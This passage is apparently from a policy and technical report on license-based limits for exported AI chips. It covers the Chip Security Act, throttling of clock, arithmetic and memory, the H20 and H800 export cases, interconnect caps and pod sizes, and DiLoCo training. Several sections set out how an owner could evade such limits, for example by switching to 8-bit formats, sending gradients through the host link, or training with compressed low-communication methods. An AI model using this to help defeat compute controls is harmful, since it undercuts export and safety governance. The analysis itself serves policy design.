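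The dispute in Congress has centered on the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which is mainly about tracking chips. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. It would also have ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and required the Commerce Department to mandate any method it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that this could mean slower chips or a kill switch, which was a fair reading of the text.

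A later version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer lists such methods in its study. Under a new clause, nothing in the measure directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause does not prohibit kill switches, and another line leaves the government's other enforcement powers intact. Supporters have described the clause as stronger than it is. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) told members of Congress that it ensures the required mechanisms won't affect how chips function, and the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* went further, claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

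The supporters' technical reply is stronger. In the method the CAIS Action Fund describes, software estimates a chip's location to within about 50 miles by timing a signal. The method cannot slow or disable the chip, which keeps working even if someone moves it. This is a good defense of location tracking, but not of offline licensing. The CAIS Action Fund agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have kill switches.

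The argument over feasibility is about tracking too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it doesn't show that Nvidia could readily build a secure halt. Reuters described stopping unlicensed chips from booting as technically more complex than verifying their location.

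By December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. A House committee had approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach them. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips shipped abroad. Nvidia had announced a few days earlier that foreign companies renting out its chips must adopt software that can track them for US government audits. Neither measure requires a chip to stop working if an unauthorized user obtains it.

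## Slowing the chip: limits on clock, arithmetic and memory

Unlike a halted chip, a slowed chip can keep an honest owner's services running until a late renewal comes through. But the designer has to decide what to slow, because training, reading a prompt and writing an answer depend on different parts of the chip.

Nvidia already uses software to slow unlicensed users. Its virtual GPU product lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share an accelerator, and each machine needs a license. According to the documentation for version 16, programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its chips, slow down 20 minutes after an unlicensed machine starts, and CUDA stops working after 24 hours. Nvidia's *Licensing* describes an AI version in which computing performance drops to "an idle level" after 20 minutes and recovers as soon as the machine gets a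 license. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server also slows down after a grace period. Customers evidently accept these terms, but the limits are only software, so they would be weak protection against an owner who controls the server and wants to remove them.

### Ways to slow a chip

The simplest method is to lower the clock speed. Arithmetic units do a fixed amount of work per tick, so halving the clock speed halves the arithmetic they do per second. Nvidia's management tool, nvidia-smi, already lets an administrator cap an accelerator's clock. A lapsed mode would need a cap that the administrator can't lift, set by the firmware that checks the license. Memory has its own clock, so a mild cap on the processor's clock leaves memory speed almost unchanged. A severe cap slows memory traffic too, because the circuits that request data run on the processor's clock. To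 cut arithmetic to 1% of its normal rate, a chip that normally runs at 1.5 gigahertz would have to run at 15 megahertz, far too slow to use its full memory bandwidth.

Running the chip only part of the time slows everything equally. A chip that works for one millisecond in every ten does a tenth of its normal arithmetic and a tenth of its memory transfers. A chatbot on this chip would just seem slow, but if the chip worked for one hour in every ten, the chatbot would be unavailable most of the day. Long cycles also make training on many chips harder, because the chips exchange updates at every step. Unless the owner lines up their working hours, training almost stops instead of slowing to the intended tenth of its normal speed.

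A designer can also switch off some of the arithmetic. The standard H100 has 132 cores, each with its own matrix units, ordinary arithmetic units and small cache. Switching off most of the cores also reduces memory traffic, because each core can request only a limited amount of data. To keep the memory at full speed, the designer can leave every core on and let the matrix units start an operation at only one in ten opportunities.

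Blocking particular number formats is less reliable. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 8-bit arithmetic, both floating-point and integer, at twice the speed of the 16-bit formats common in training. If the lapsed mode blocked only 16-bit formats, an owner could switch to 8-bit ones, which are harder to train with but faster. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer units as separate things to meter, and limiting one would leave the other free. Even with every matrix unit off, an H100's ordinary units can perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is about 7% of its normal 16-bit matrix speed, so turning off the matrix units can't by itself meet a target of 1%.

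A power cap is a poor way to set a precise limit on a chip's speed. When a chip reaches its cap, which on the H100 is configurable up to 700 watts, the firmware lowers the clock and voltage until the chip draws less. Power falls faster than speed, because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. In a simple model, power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If voltage falls in step with the clock, power falls with the cube of the speed, so a chip on half its normal power keeps 79% of its speed. Real products show a similar pattern. Nvidia (2024) lists a card version of the H100 with a limit of 350 watts and 80% of the arithmetic speed of the 700-watt version, although the two also differ in other ways. A cap of 7 watts would shut the chip down instead of slowing it to 1% of its speed, because the memory and idle circuits alone need more than that.

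To slow the memory, the circuit that controls it can insert pauses between transfers while it keeps refreshing the contents.

### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates how fast a chip can do a given piece of work. It uses two limits: how fast the arithmetic units can calculate, and how fast the memory can supply them with data. The second limit depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs per byte fetched from memory. The estimate is:

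speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upward and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof.

For the H100, the datasheet gives 1,979 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in BF16, a common 16-bit format. This figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that developers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. As Nvidia explains in a footnote, the speed without sparsity is half as high, so the figure for ordinary "dense" work is about 989 teraflops. The memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. The two limits are equal at:

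989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte

Below this balance point memory sets the speed, and above it arithmetic does.

Decoding, which produces the answer token by token, is far below the balance point for a single request. For each token, the chip performs two operations with each 16-bit (two-byte) weight, a multiplication and an addition, which works out to one operation per byte. Serving several requests together in a batch raises this number, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. A batch of 30 requests gives about 30 operations per byte, and arithmetic becomes the limit only at about 295 requests.

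Training and prefill (the phase that reads the prompt) are well above the balance point. They process thousands of tokens at once, so the chip performs thousands of operations with each weight it fetches.

### Cutting arithmetic

If a lapsed H100 keeps its full memory bandwidth but only 10% of its arithmetic, or 98.9 teraflops, training slows tenfold. The balance point falls to about 30 operations per byte, so decoding doesn't slow until the chip serves more than about 30 requests at once. If the chip keeps 1% of its arithmetic, training slows a hundredfold and decoding slows above about three requests.

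As an example, take a model with 30 billion 16-bit weights. It fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Fetching all the weights takes 60 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.018 seconds, so each request can receive at most 56 tokens per second. The roofline model gives these speeds:

| Arithmetic kept | Training speed | Time to read a 2,000-token prompt | Tokens per second per request, 1 request | 30 requests | 300 requests |
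|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.12 seconds | 56 | 56 | 55 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2 seconds | 56 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 12 seconds | 56 | 5.5 | 0.55 |

A person chatting alone with this model would notice only the slower start, even at 1%. A company that serves 300 requests per chip would be much worse off, because the throttle also caps the chip's total output. Across all requests, the chip can decode up to about 16,500 tokens per second at full speed, 1,650 at 10% and 165 at 1%. To keep its answers fast, the company would need many more chips.

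Accelerators typically use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training, according to Somala's *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In the roofline model, 10% corresponds to a batch size of about 30. Typical token generation would therefore just fit under a throttle that limits arithmetic to 10% of capacity, although services vary widely.

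These calculations assume that chips reach both peak speeds, but real chips fall short. They also leave out the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip keeps for each request and that grows with the length of the text. Requests can't share these caches as they share weights, so long texts add memory traffic and make an arithmetic throttle matter less. The example model also leaves only 20 gigabytes for the caches, so a chip might never have room for 300 long requests at once.

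Model design can shift the limits in either direction. Somala notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90%, which makes arithmetic the limit more often for short and medium-length texts. Storing weights in 8 bits while calculating in 16 doubles the operations per byte, so the 10% throttle would start to matter at about 15 requests instead of 30. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which has the opposite effect. Requests in the same batch then share fewer weights, so it takes a larger batch to reach the arithmetic limit.

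Reinforcement learning slows less than pre-training because it involves so much decoding. Suppose a run spends 80% of its time producing attempts, in batches of 30, and 20% adjusting the weights. With 10% of the arithmetic, the first part takes as long as before and the second takes ten times as long:

0.8 + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8

The run slows by a factor of 2.8 rather than 10, and at a residual rate of 1% it slows by a factor of about 28. This case favors the owner, because a run that normally uses much larger batches would slow more. Still, when the residual rate is chosen for pre-training, it can slow reinforcement learning by only a third or a quarter of the intended factor.

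The gap between arithmetic and memory is also growing. *Agora* (McDougall, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a paper on cloud prices, found that arithmetic has kept getting cheaper while memory bandwidth has not. Somala estimates that arithmetic grows about 3 times every two years and bandwidth 1.6 times. At those rates, the balance point nearly doubles every two years. A 10% throttle that spares 30 requests on an H100 would spare about 55 on a chip two years newer and more than 100 on one four years newer. To keep the same restriction on decoding, the designer has to lower the percentage with each generation.

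### Cutting memory bandwidth instead

A memory throttle has roughly the opposite effect. At 10% of normal bandwidth, the H100's balance point rises to about 2,950 operations per byte. Decoding performs far fewer operations per byte, so the example model produces 5.6 tokens per second for each request instead of 56. Larger batches don't reduce that speed further until they reach nearly 3,000 requests, but few chips have enough memory for that many.

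Reducing memory bandwidth slows training less. Training's main operation is multiplying large matrices, for instance two with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns each, which takes 2 × 8,192³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving 3 × 8,192² × 2 bytes if it moves each number only once. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 8,192 ÷ 3, or about 2,730 operations per byte. At 10% of normal bandwidth, this multiplication still runs at 93% of its usual speed, and at 1% it runs at about 9%.

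A whole training run would slow more than this, because some steps, such as updating the weights, do little arithmetic for each byte they move. If such steps normally take 10% of the time, a run at 10% bandwidth takes about twice as long and a run at 1% takes about 20 times as long. The owner can recover some of the lost speed by rewriting software to keep more data in the chip's caches. Ma and colleagues simulated only inference, so their results don't show how much training would slow in practice.

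A memory throttle is therefore a bad choice for pausing frontier training, because it would cripple public services long before it did comparable harm to a training run. It makes more sense against theft, combined with an arithmetic limit, since the thief would then have neither a good training chip nor a good inference chip to sell.

### The meaning of "1% of performance"

The RAND scheme's fallback, which Ansari gives as 1% of "computational performance", could describe several quite different chips. This table shows how much of its normal speed an H100 would keep under three readings, using the examples above:

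| What falls to 1% | Large matrix multiplications | Decoding, 1 request | Decoding, 30 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Memory bandwidth | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Running time | 1% | 1% | 1% |

One person can use the 30-billion-weight model almost normally under the first reading, but must wait nearly two seconds for each token under the other two.

Even "1% of arithmetic" is unclear unless the limit specifies which peak speed it refers to. The highest figure on the H100 datasheet is 3,958 teraflops, for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. One percent of that is about 40 teraflops, or 4% of the dense 16-bit speed. If lapsed chips could do 16-bit work at that rate, 100,000 of them would finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 20 years, rather than the 79 years it takes at r = 1%. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* measures a chip's licensed budget in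 operations, but similarly gives no unit for the "severe slowdowns" that follow when the budget runs out.

A usable specification would state which quantity is limited, which number formats the limit covers, and the limit's absolute value. For an H100, it might allow at most 9.9 trillion matrix operations per second across all formats combined, with memory at full speed. It would also need to limit the ordinary arithmetic units, which could otherwise perform almost seven times as many operations per second.

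### The H20, a chip with less arithmetic

Nvidia's H20 resembles an H100 with its arithmetic throttled. Nvidia designed it for China under US export rules that restricted a chip's arithmetic but not its memory bandwidth. The H20 is a separate product, and no license can make it faster, but its sales offer rare evidence of how much buyers value a chip with throttled arithmetic.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
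| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | 989 teraflops | 148 teraflops (15%) |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Balance point | 295 operations per byte | 37 operations per byte |

The roofline model predicts that the H20 will decode 19% faster than the H100 in small batches, because its memory is 19% faster. The advantage should disappear at about 44 requests per batch, and at 300 the H20 should reach about 15% of the H100's speed.

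Somala's performance figures roughly fit this prediction. He reports that the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at its peak, and has 25% less delay between tokens in small batches. Bandwidth alone would explain a reduction in delay of about 16%. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also called the H20 20% faster, but for inference in general, which is too broad because the H20 can be slower when prompts are long. With the example model, a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the H20 should finish in 8.3 seconds and the H100 in 9.1. With a 20,000-token prompt, which can easily occur when a model works through a company's documents or code, the H20 needs 15.6 seconds and the H100 only 10.2.

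Buyers still valued the H20 highly. In the spring of 2025, IFP reported pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. That is roughly $12,000 each for chips with 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. A thief could probably also find buyers for H100s that had lost only their arithmetic speed.

IFP and Somala both wanted the United States to stop the sales. They argued that the export rules focused on training and overlooked how much inference now helps build better models, through reinforcement learning and the generation of training data. IFP proposed that the rules also restrict memory bandwidth. The case for selling was mainly commercial. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* quotes Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, as saying that American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while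 keeping the best ones back. Somala's account of DeepSeek's smaller cache weakens his argument somewhat, because models with that design gain less from the H20's fast memory on shorter texts.

The H20 also had some use for training. IFP inferred from Tencent's reports, without direct confirmation, that Tencent had probably already used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large language model. Together, 1.3 million H20s can do about as much arithmetic as 195,000 H100s. Under the assumptions of the earlier training-time formula, 100,000 H20s would need 5.3 years for a run of 10^27 operations. All 1.3 million would need about five months, if one company owned them and could connect them. Cutting arithmetic speed to 15% is therefore a serious obstacle for a small fleet but only a modest one for a buyer with this many chips.

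The US government has changed its policy on the H20 more than once. In April 2025 it began requiring a special license to export the chip, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. The Decoder quoted Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, as saying of the H20's chip family, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply." In July the government told Nvidia that it could resume sales, and in August it announced plans to take 15% of the proceeds. But Fortune (2025) reported later that month that Nvidia had earned nothing from H20 sales to China in its latest quarter and that no regulation had put the 15% arrangement into effect.

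The trade then moved to the H200, a more powerful member of the Hopper family. The United States eased its licensing policy for that chip in January 2026, but Beijing restricted imports. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't name the H20, but it is also a Hopper product. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported an Nvidia spokesperson's statement that H200 shipments had stopped despite prior approvals, so a lack of American permission does not fully explain the halt.

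## Cutting the links between chips

A lapsed chip could also keep its full arithmetic and memory speed but lose its fast links to most other chips. Its owner could still serve any model that fits on a small group of chips, but a training run spread over thousands of them would run far more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on what the chips have to send each other and how fast the remaining links are.

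### How developers divide a training run

Developers split a large run across chips in several ways at once, and each way sends different data.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips. Each chip computes part of a result, and the chips combine their parts before the next operation starts. They usually do this four times per layer, twice while the model processes the text and twice while the software calculates corrections to the weights. If the model has 100 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, the chips combine about 13 megabytes of results per token. The chips often wait for these exchanges, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group connected by NVLink.

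Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. Each group sends its results to the group that holds the next layers, and later receives corrections back from it. In the same model, this traffic is only 32 kilobytes per token in each direction at each boundary between groups.

With data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different text. After every step, the copies average their gradients, the numbers that indicate how each weight should change. Each weight has one gradient, so the traffic between copies grows with the size of the model, not with the amount of text.

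Models that use only some of their weights for each token often add expert parallelism, which sends each token's data to the chips that hold the relevant weights and back.

If a pod has enough memory for a full copy of the model, the traffic from tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism can stay inside it, and only the gradients have to cross between pods.

### The time to exchange gradients

A model with 10^12 weights has 2 terabytes of gradients in a 16-bit format. In a common method of averaging, software cuts the gradients into as many slices as there are pods. Each slice travels around the pods and collects their contributions, and then the finished average travels around again. With n pods, each pod sends:

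2 × (n − 1) ÷ n × 2 TB ≈ 4 TB

It also receives about 4 terabytes. Links between racks run at 100 to 800 gigabits (12.5 to 100 gigabytes) per second, according to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*. A training cluster uses many of these links in parallel, so the exchange takes seconds.

Researchers have proposed far lower caps, though these differ by as much as a factor of 1,000. Lucid Computing, a company that works on verifying how chips are used, would allow each pod 125 megabytes per second under the design in its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, settled on 1 megabyte per second, and Scher and Thiergart suggested 125 kilobytes. The next table uses each figure as the limit for a whole pod and adds a milder cap of 1 gigabyte per second. Its results hold if a normal training step takes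 20 seconds and the developer doesn't change the training method.

| Cap per pod | Time to exchange 4 TB | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 67 minutes | 200 times |
| 125 MB/s | 8.9 hours | 1,600 times |
| 1 MB/s | 46 days | 200,000 times |
| 125 KB/s | 370 days | 1.6 million times |

Even the mildest cap exceeds the 100-times benchmark. But a developer facing such delays would switch to a method that exchanges gradients less often or compresses them, so the large numbers in the last column are partly a safety margin against such methods.

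The cap must also apply to the pod as a whole. If each of 72 chips may send 1 gigabyte per second, the pod can send 72 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes 56 seconds instead of 67 minutes and training slows less than fourfold. A chip can only limit its own links, so a designer who wants to limit the pod to 1 megabyte per second has to cap each chip at about 14 kilobytes per second.

Capping a pod's outside links does not affect training inside it. Lucid Computing estimates that one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips would need about 110 years for a training run of 10^27 operations. It could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about 1.1 years, and an owner with a thousand racks could do a thousand such runs at once. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that much of the computing in AI development goes into experiments rather than final training runs. Small experiments fit inside a pod, so the search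 for better algorithms could continue at nearly full speed after the license lapses.

Reinforcement learning could also partly continue. Many pods can attempt a task and send their attempts as text, which takes little bandwidth, to one pod that adjusts the weights. That pod then has to send the new weights back. For 10^12 weights in 8 bits, this takes 2.2 hours at 125 megabytes per second and almost 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. Training this way might therefore still work under the higher cap, as long as the model is small enough for one pod to train.

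### The H800, a mild limit that failed

The United States has already tried limiting link speed, though through an export rule rather than a license condition. Its 2022 controls covered powerful chips whose links to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that kept the arithmetic speed but cut NVLink from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Washington extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought some legally.

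DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, a model with 671 billion weights that competed with the best American models when it appeared in December 2024. According to the company's technical report, the whole training process used 2,048 H800s and took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip worked throughout. IFP's *The H20 Problem* cites DeepSeek's training on legally sold American chips as a consequence of acting too late.

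The engineers worked around the slower links by avoiding tensor parallelism in training and having chips send data while they were calculating. They also had an easier task than the owner of a lapsed chip would, because the cut affected only the links within each eight-chip server, and the network between servers ran at its usual speed. Good software can mostly hide the slowdown when a link keeps 44% of its speed, but the caps in the table are at least 400 times lower than the H800's NVLink speed, and they apply to a whole pod. V3 is therefore strong evidence against mild limits but little evidence about severe ones.

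### Ways to cut links at a lapse

The simplest method is a fixed pod. The manufacturer gives each chip a signed list of partners, and every chip has a private key to prove its identity. While its license is current, a chip accepts fast connections from any other licensed chip. After the license lapses, it accepts them only from the partners on its list. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp's group at RAND, which called it "Fixed Set".

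Repairs complicate this arrangement. When one chip in a pod fails, its replacement isn't on the other chips' lists, so the pod needs a new list signed by the manufacturer or the licensing authority. If the signer approves new lists too freely, an owner can gradually assemble a larger pod. If the signer refuses to approve any after a lapse, each chip that fails shrinks a pod that may be serving customers.

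An adjustable cap on the number of partners would be more flexible. Each license could set how many other chips a chip may connect to after the lapse, so the authority could lower the number as chips became faster. But a cap on partners alone does not limit the size of the group. In the ring method of averaging gradients, each chip sends data only to the next one in the ring, so a hundred thousand chips could train together with two partners each. To prevent this, each chip must also check that all its partners have the same membership list, which makes the group a pod of adjustable size.

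A third possibility is to encrypt the links with keys that expire with the license. The license would contain a secret, and chips would need the current secret to connect outside their pod. The firmware would erase the secret when the license lapses. An attacker who tampers with one chip to keep its secret would gain little, because the other chips would no longer accept it. The practical difficulty is renewal, because chips that have loaded the next license couldn't communicate with chips that haven't. Each chip would therefore have to accept both secrets for a while.

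All three methods need something to control the connections securely. Scher and Thiergart discuss attaching a secure processor to the AI chip to control which other chips it interacts with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They are more optimistic than Ansari, who rates link limits inside the chip as "speculative".

The chip must also limit what it sends over its slower link to the host computer. Zhang, in *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured 392 gigabytes per second between two servers over InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in AI clusters. With InfiniBand switched off, the servers could still exchange 3.19 gigabytes per second over ordinary Ethernet, enough to move 4 terabytes in 21 minutes. If a lapsed chip closed only its fast links, its owner could copy gradients to the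 host and send them from there. The chip can't detect where the host sends the data, so it has to cap all the bytes that leave through the host link, including answers for customers.

A cap is much easier to build into a data center's network equipment, and operators can already set a speed limit on a switch or network card. Nvidia says a separate network processor in its Vera Rubin NVL72 system controls all network traffic to and from each compute node. But the operator owns this equipment, and Nvidia presents the control as a way for cloud companies to manage their own systems. A thief can take the chips without the switches, and a dishonest owner can replace the switches. Limits of this kind need inspectors or sealed enclosures, so testing them can show how a cap affects training but not whether a chip could enforce one after its license lapses.

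### Tests of bandwidth limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the most detailed test in July 2026. They wanted to know whether training and inference differ enough in traffic for a single limit to separate them. Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, supervised the project.

They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers and could carry at most 12.5 gigabytes per second. The accelerators had no NVLink, so even within a server they exchanged data at only about 32 gigabytes per second. Software on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds.

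For training, they adjusted Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, for 400 steps and trained a small mixture-of-experts model. For inference, they served a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, generated images with Stable Diffusion XL, and made five-second videos with Wan 2.2.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text inference | about 10 KB/s |
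| Image generation | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | below 1 MB/s |
| Low-communication training | spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, with no traffic in between |

These results support the basic idea, because ordinary training sent at least 200,000 times as much data as text inference. The pattern is similar in the same paper's estimates for larger systems. Training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, would require roughly 100 gigabytes per second, while a 72-chip inference system would need about 1.4 megabytes.

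They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would prevent a forbidden run from finishing in a reasonable time. They measured traffic but report no training speeds under an enforced cap, so the slowdown has to be inferred. The ordinary Llama run moved more than 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, so it must have lasted about an hour and a half. At 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer would take 116 days, roughly 2,000 times as long.

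Low-communication training is harder to stop with a traffic cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains separately and the two exchange updates only every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitoring system caught the run easily, because spikes of hundreds of megabytes per second look nothing like inference. No one monitors a lapsed chip for spikes, though, and the chip can only hold traffic to the cap. At 1 megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes take 28 hours to send, so the cap would have slowed this run only about 20-fold. That estimate depends on one small model and on how often the servers exchanged updates, but it shows that a limit can be much better for detecting a workload than for stopping it.

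The setup also made a clear separation more likely. The ordinary training runs spread the model's weights over both servers and fetched them again at every step, which sends more data than exchanging gradients alone, while the text model ran on a single server. The tests didn't cover large models, which often run on dozens of accelerators in many servers. They also left out reinforcement learning and LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of additional weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list most of these limitations and add that an owner could easily falsify the readings, because the monitor is only software on the owner's machines.

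Image generation came closest to the cap, reaching 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds on hardware far smaller than a 72-chip rack. A full rack that generates images for the public would need a higher cap, but every increase also helps someone trying to train a model.

The engineering firm Amodo Design built another prototype in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it used data processing units, programmable processors that handle network traffic, to limit bandwidth at the level of the tray, the removable unit that holds a few of a rack's accelerators. They consider it a success but mention no models, speeds or slowdowns. The prototype is evidence that available equipment can apply such a cap, but it doesn't help estimate how much a cap slows training.

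### The size of the pod

A pod has to be large enough to serve the models that people use. A model with 10^12 weights takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a lapsed mode that limited an owner to eight-chip pods would prevent them from serving this model almost as effectively as a full halt. Sixteen H100s could hold the weights, with 280 gigabytes left for key-value caches.

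Splitting the model across two small pods would not help much. If each token's data takes 32 kilobytes, a link of 1 megabyte per second can carry about 30 tokens per second for all users together. Even a link of 125 megabytes per second could carry only about 3,800, while Lucid Computing expects a 72-chip rack to produce roughly 100,000 tokens per second.

Large services also use fast links between servers. *DualPath* (2026) describes a system for serving AI agents that reserves about 99% of its InfiniBand bandwidth for the running model's traffic. Some operators read prompts on one set of chips and write the answers on another, so they must transfer the conversation's cache between them. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) calculates that an older type of 70-billion-weight model fills a 100-gigabit link with only 1.16 requests per second. Each request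 therefore moves about 10.8 gigabytes, which would take three hours at 1 megabyte per second. A newer design moves about an eighth as much, but that would still take 22 minutes, which is too long to wait for an answer. After a lapse, each pod would have to both read prompts and write answers, and operators would need software ready for the change.

Pods of about a hundred chips avoid most of these problems. Scher and Thiergart use 128 chips as an example. Lucid Computing proposes a 72-chip rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights and leave about 7 terabytes for caches.

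Memory also limits the models that such a pod can train. Besides the weights, training stores gradients and running averages of past corrections, which together take 8 to 16 bytes per weight by Lucid Computing's figures. The rack that serves 6 trillion weights can therefore train a model of only about 0.8 to 1.7 trillion. A larger model has to be spread over several pods, which puts the heavier traffic within each copy of the model onto the slow links. For a model of 60 trillion weights, Lucid Computing estimates a slowdown of at least 350 times, even with methods that reduce communication. The estimate also depends on a router that sends requests to pods at random, so that pods can't easily pass data to each other. A lapsed chip could not provide this. Nobody has tested the design, and the company produced the calculations with Anthropic's Claude.

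A pod size fixed at the factory would become too permissive as chips get faster. 128 H100s, at the speed and utilization assumed for them earlier, would take about six years to perform 10^25 operations, while Lucid Computing's newer rack would take 1.1 years with only 72 chips. A limit based on the pod's total arithmetic and memory would stay useful longer than a limit on the number of chips.

The pod also has to load its models. Scher and Thiergart calculated that this could take about 75 days, the time needed to transfer 810 gigabytes at 125 kilobytes per second. A pod that lost power after a lapse would be useless for most of that time unless it kept a copy of the model on its own disks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts of faster transfer, or using a trusted server to check the weights before they enter. They also note that loading a model moves data in only one direction.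 A lapsed chip could therefore accept incoming data quickly while limiting what it sends, because gradients have to leave a pod before other pods can use them. AI companies already have a reason to limit outgoing traffic, and Anthropic does so to make its models' weights harder to steal.

Link limits would do little to deter theft, since a stolen NVL72 rack is already a complete pod.

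## Training with little communication: does it defeat link limits?

The delays calculated so far for link limits assume that pods exchange gradients at every training step. With DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each pod instead trains alone for tens or hundreds of steps between exchanges, and developers can compress the updates it sends. These methods defeat limits of around 100 megabytes per second or more. Limits of around 100 kilobytes per second probably still work against pre-training. The limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose is in doubt.

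### How DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. Every pod starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each pod trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps. It uses an ordinary optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and sends nothing to the other pods.
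3. Each pod subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The pods average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the old weights. Every pod receives the result, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two pods change it to 0.46 and 0.42. The average decrease is 0.06, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.44. The outer optimizer usually has momentum, so it keeps moving in the direction of earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered this weight, the new value will be somewhat below 0.44. In DiLoCo's experiments, momentum produced much better models than simple averaging.

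The copies drift apart while they train alone, and averaging several good models doesn't always produce a good one. This problem tends to grow with the number of pods and the length of H.

### Compression and overlap

Developers can cut each exchange to a quarter of its size by storing each difference in 4 bits instead of 16. They can also send only the largest differences. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the model into blocks of 4,096 weights and sent 64 differences from each. Each difference took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits. At 32 bits per weight, it would have needed 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each group of chips saved what it had left out and added that to later updates, so small changes weren't lost.

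Pods can also train while they exchange data. In Streaming DiLoCo, they divide the model into fragments and exchange one at a time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) used 24 fragments in a 24-step cycle and allowed two training steps for each exchange. Streaming doesn't reduce the total traffic, but the chips never have to wait if the link can carry the average load. It also smooths the spikes that made DiLoCo easy to detect in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test.

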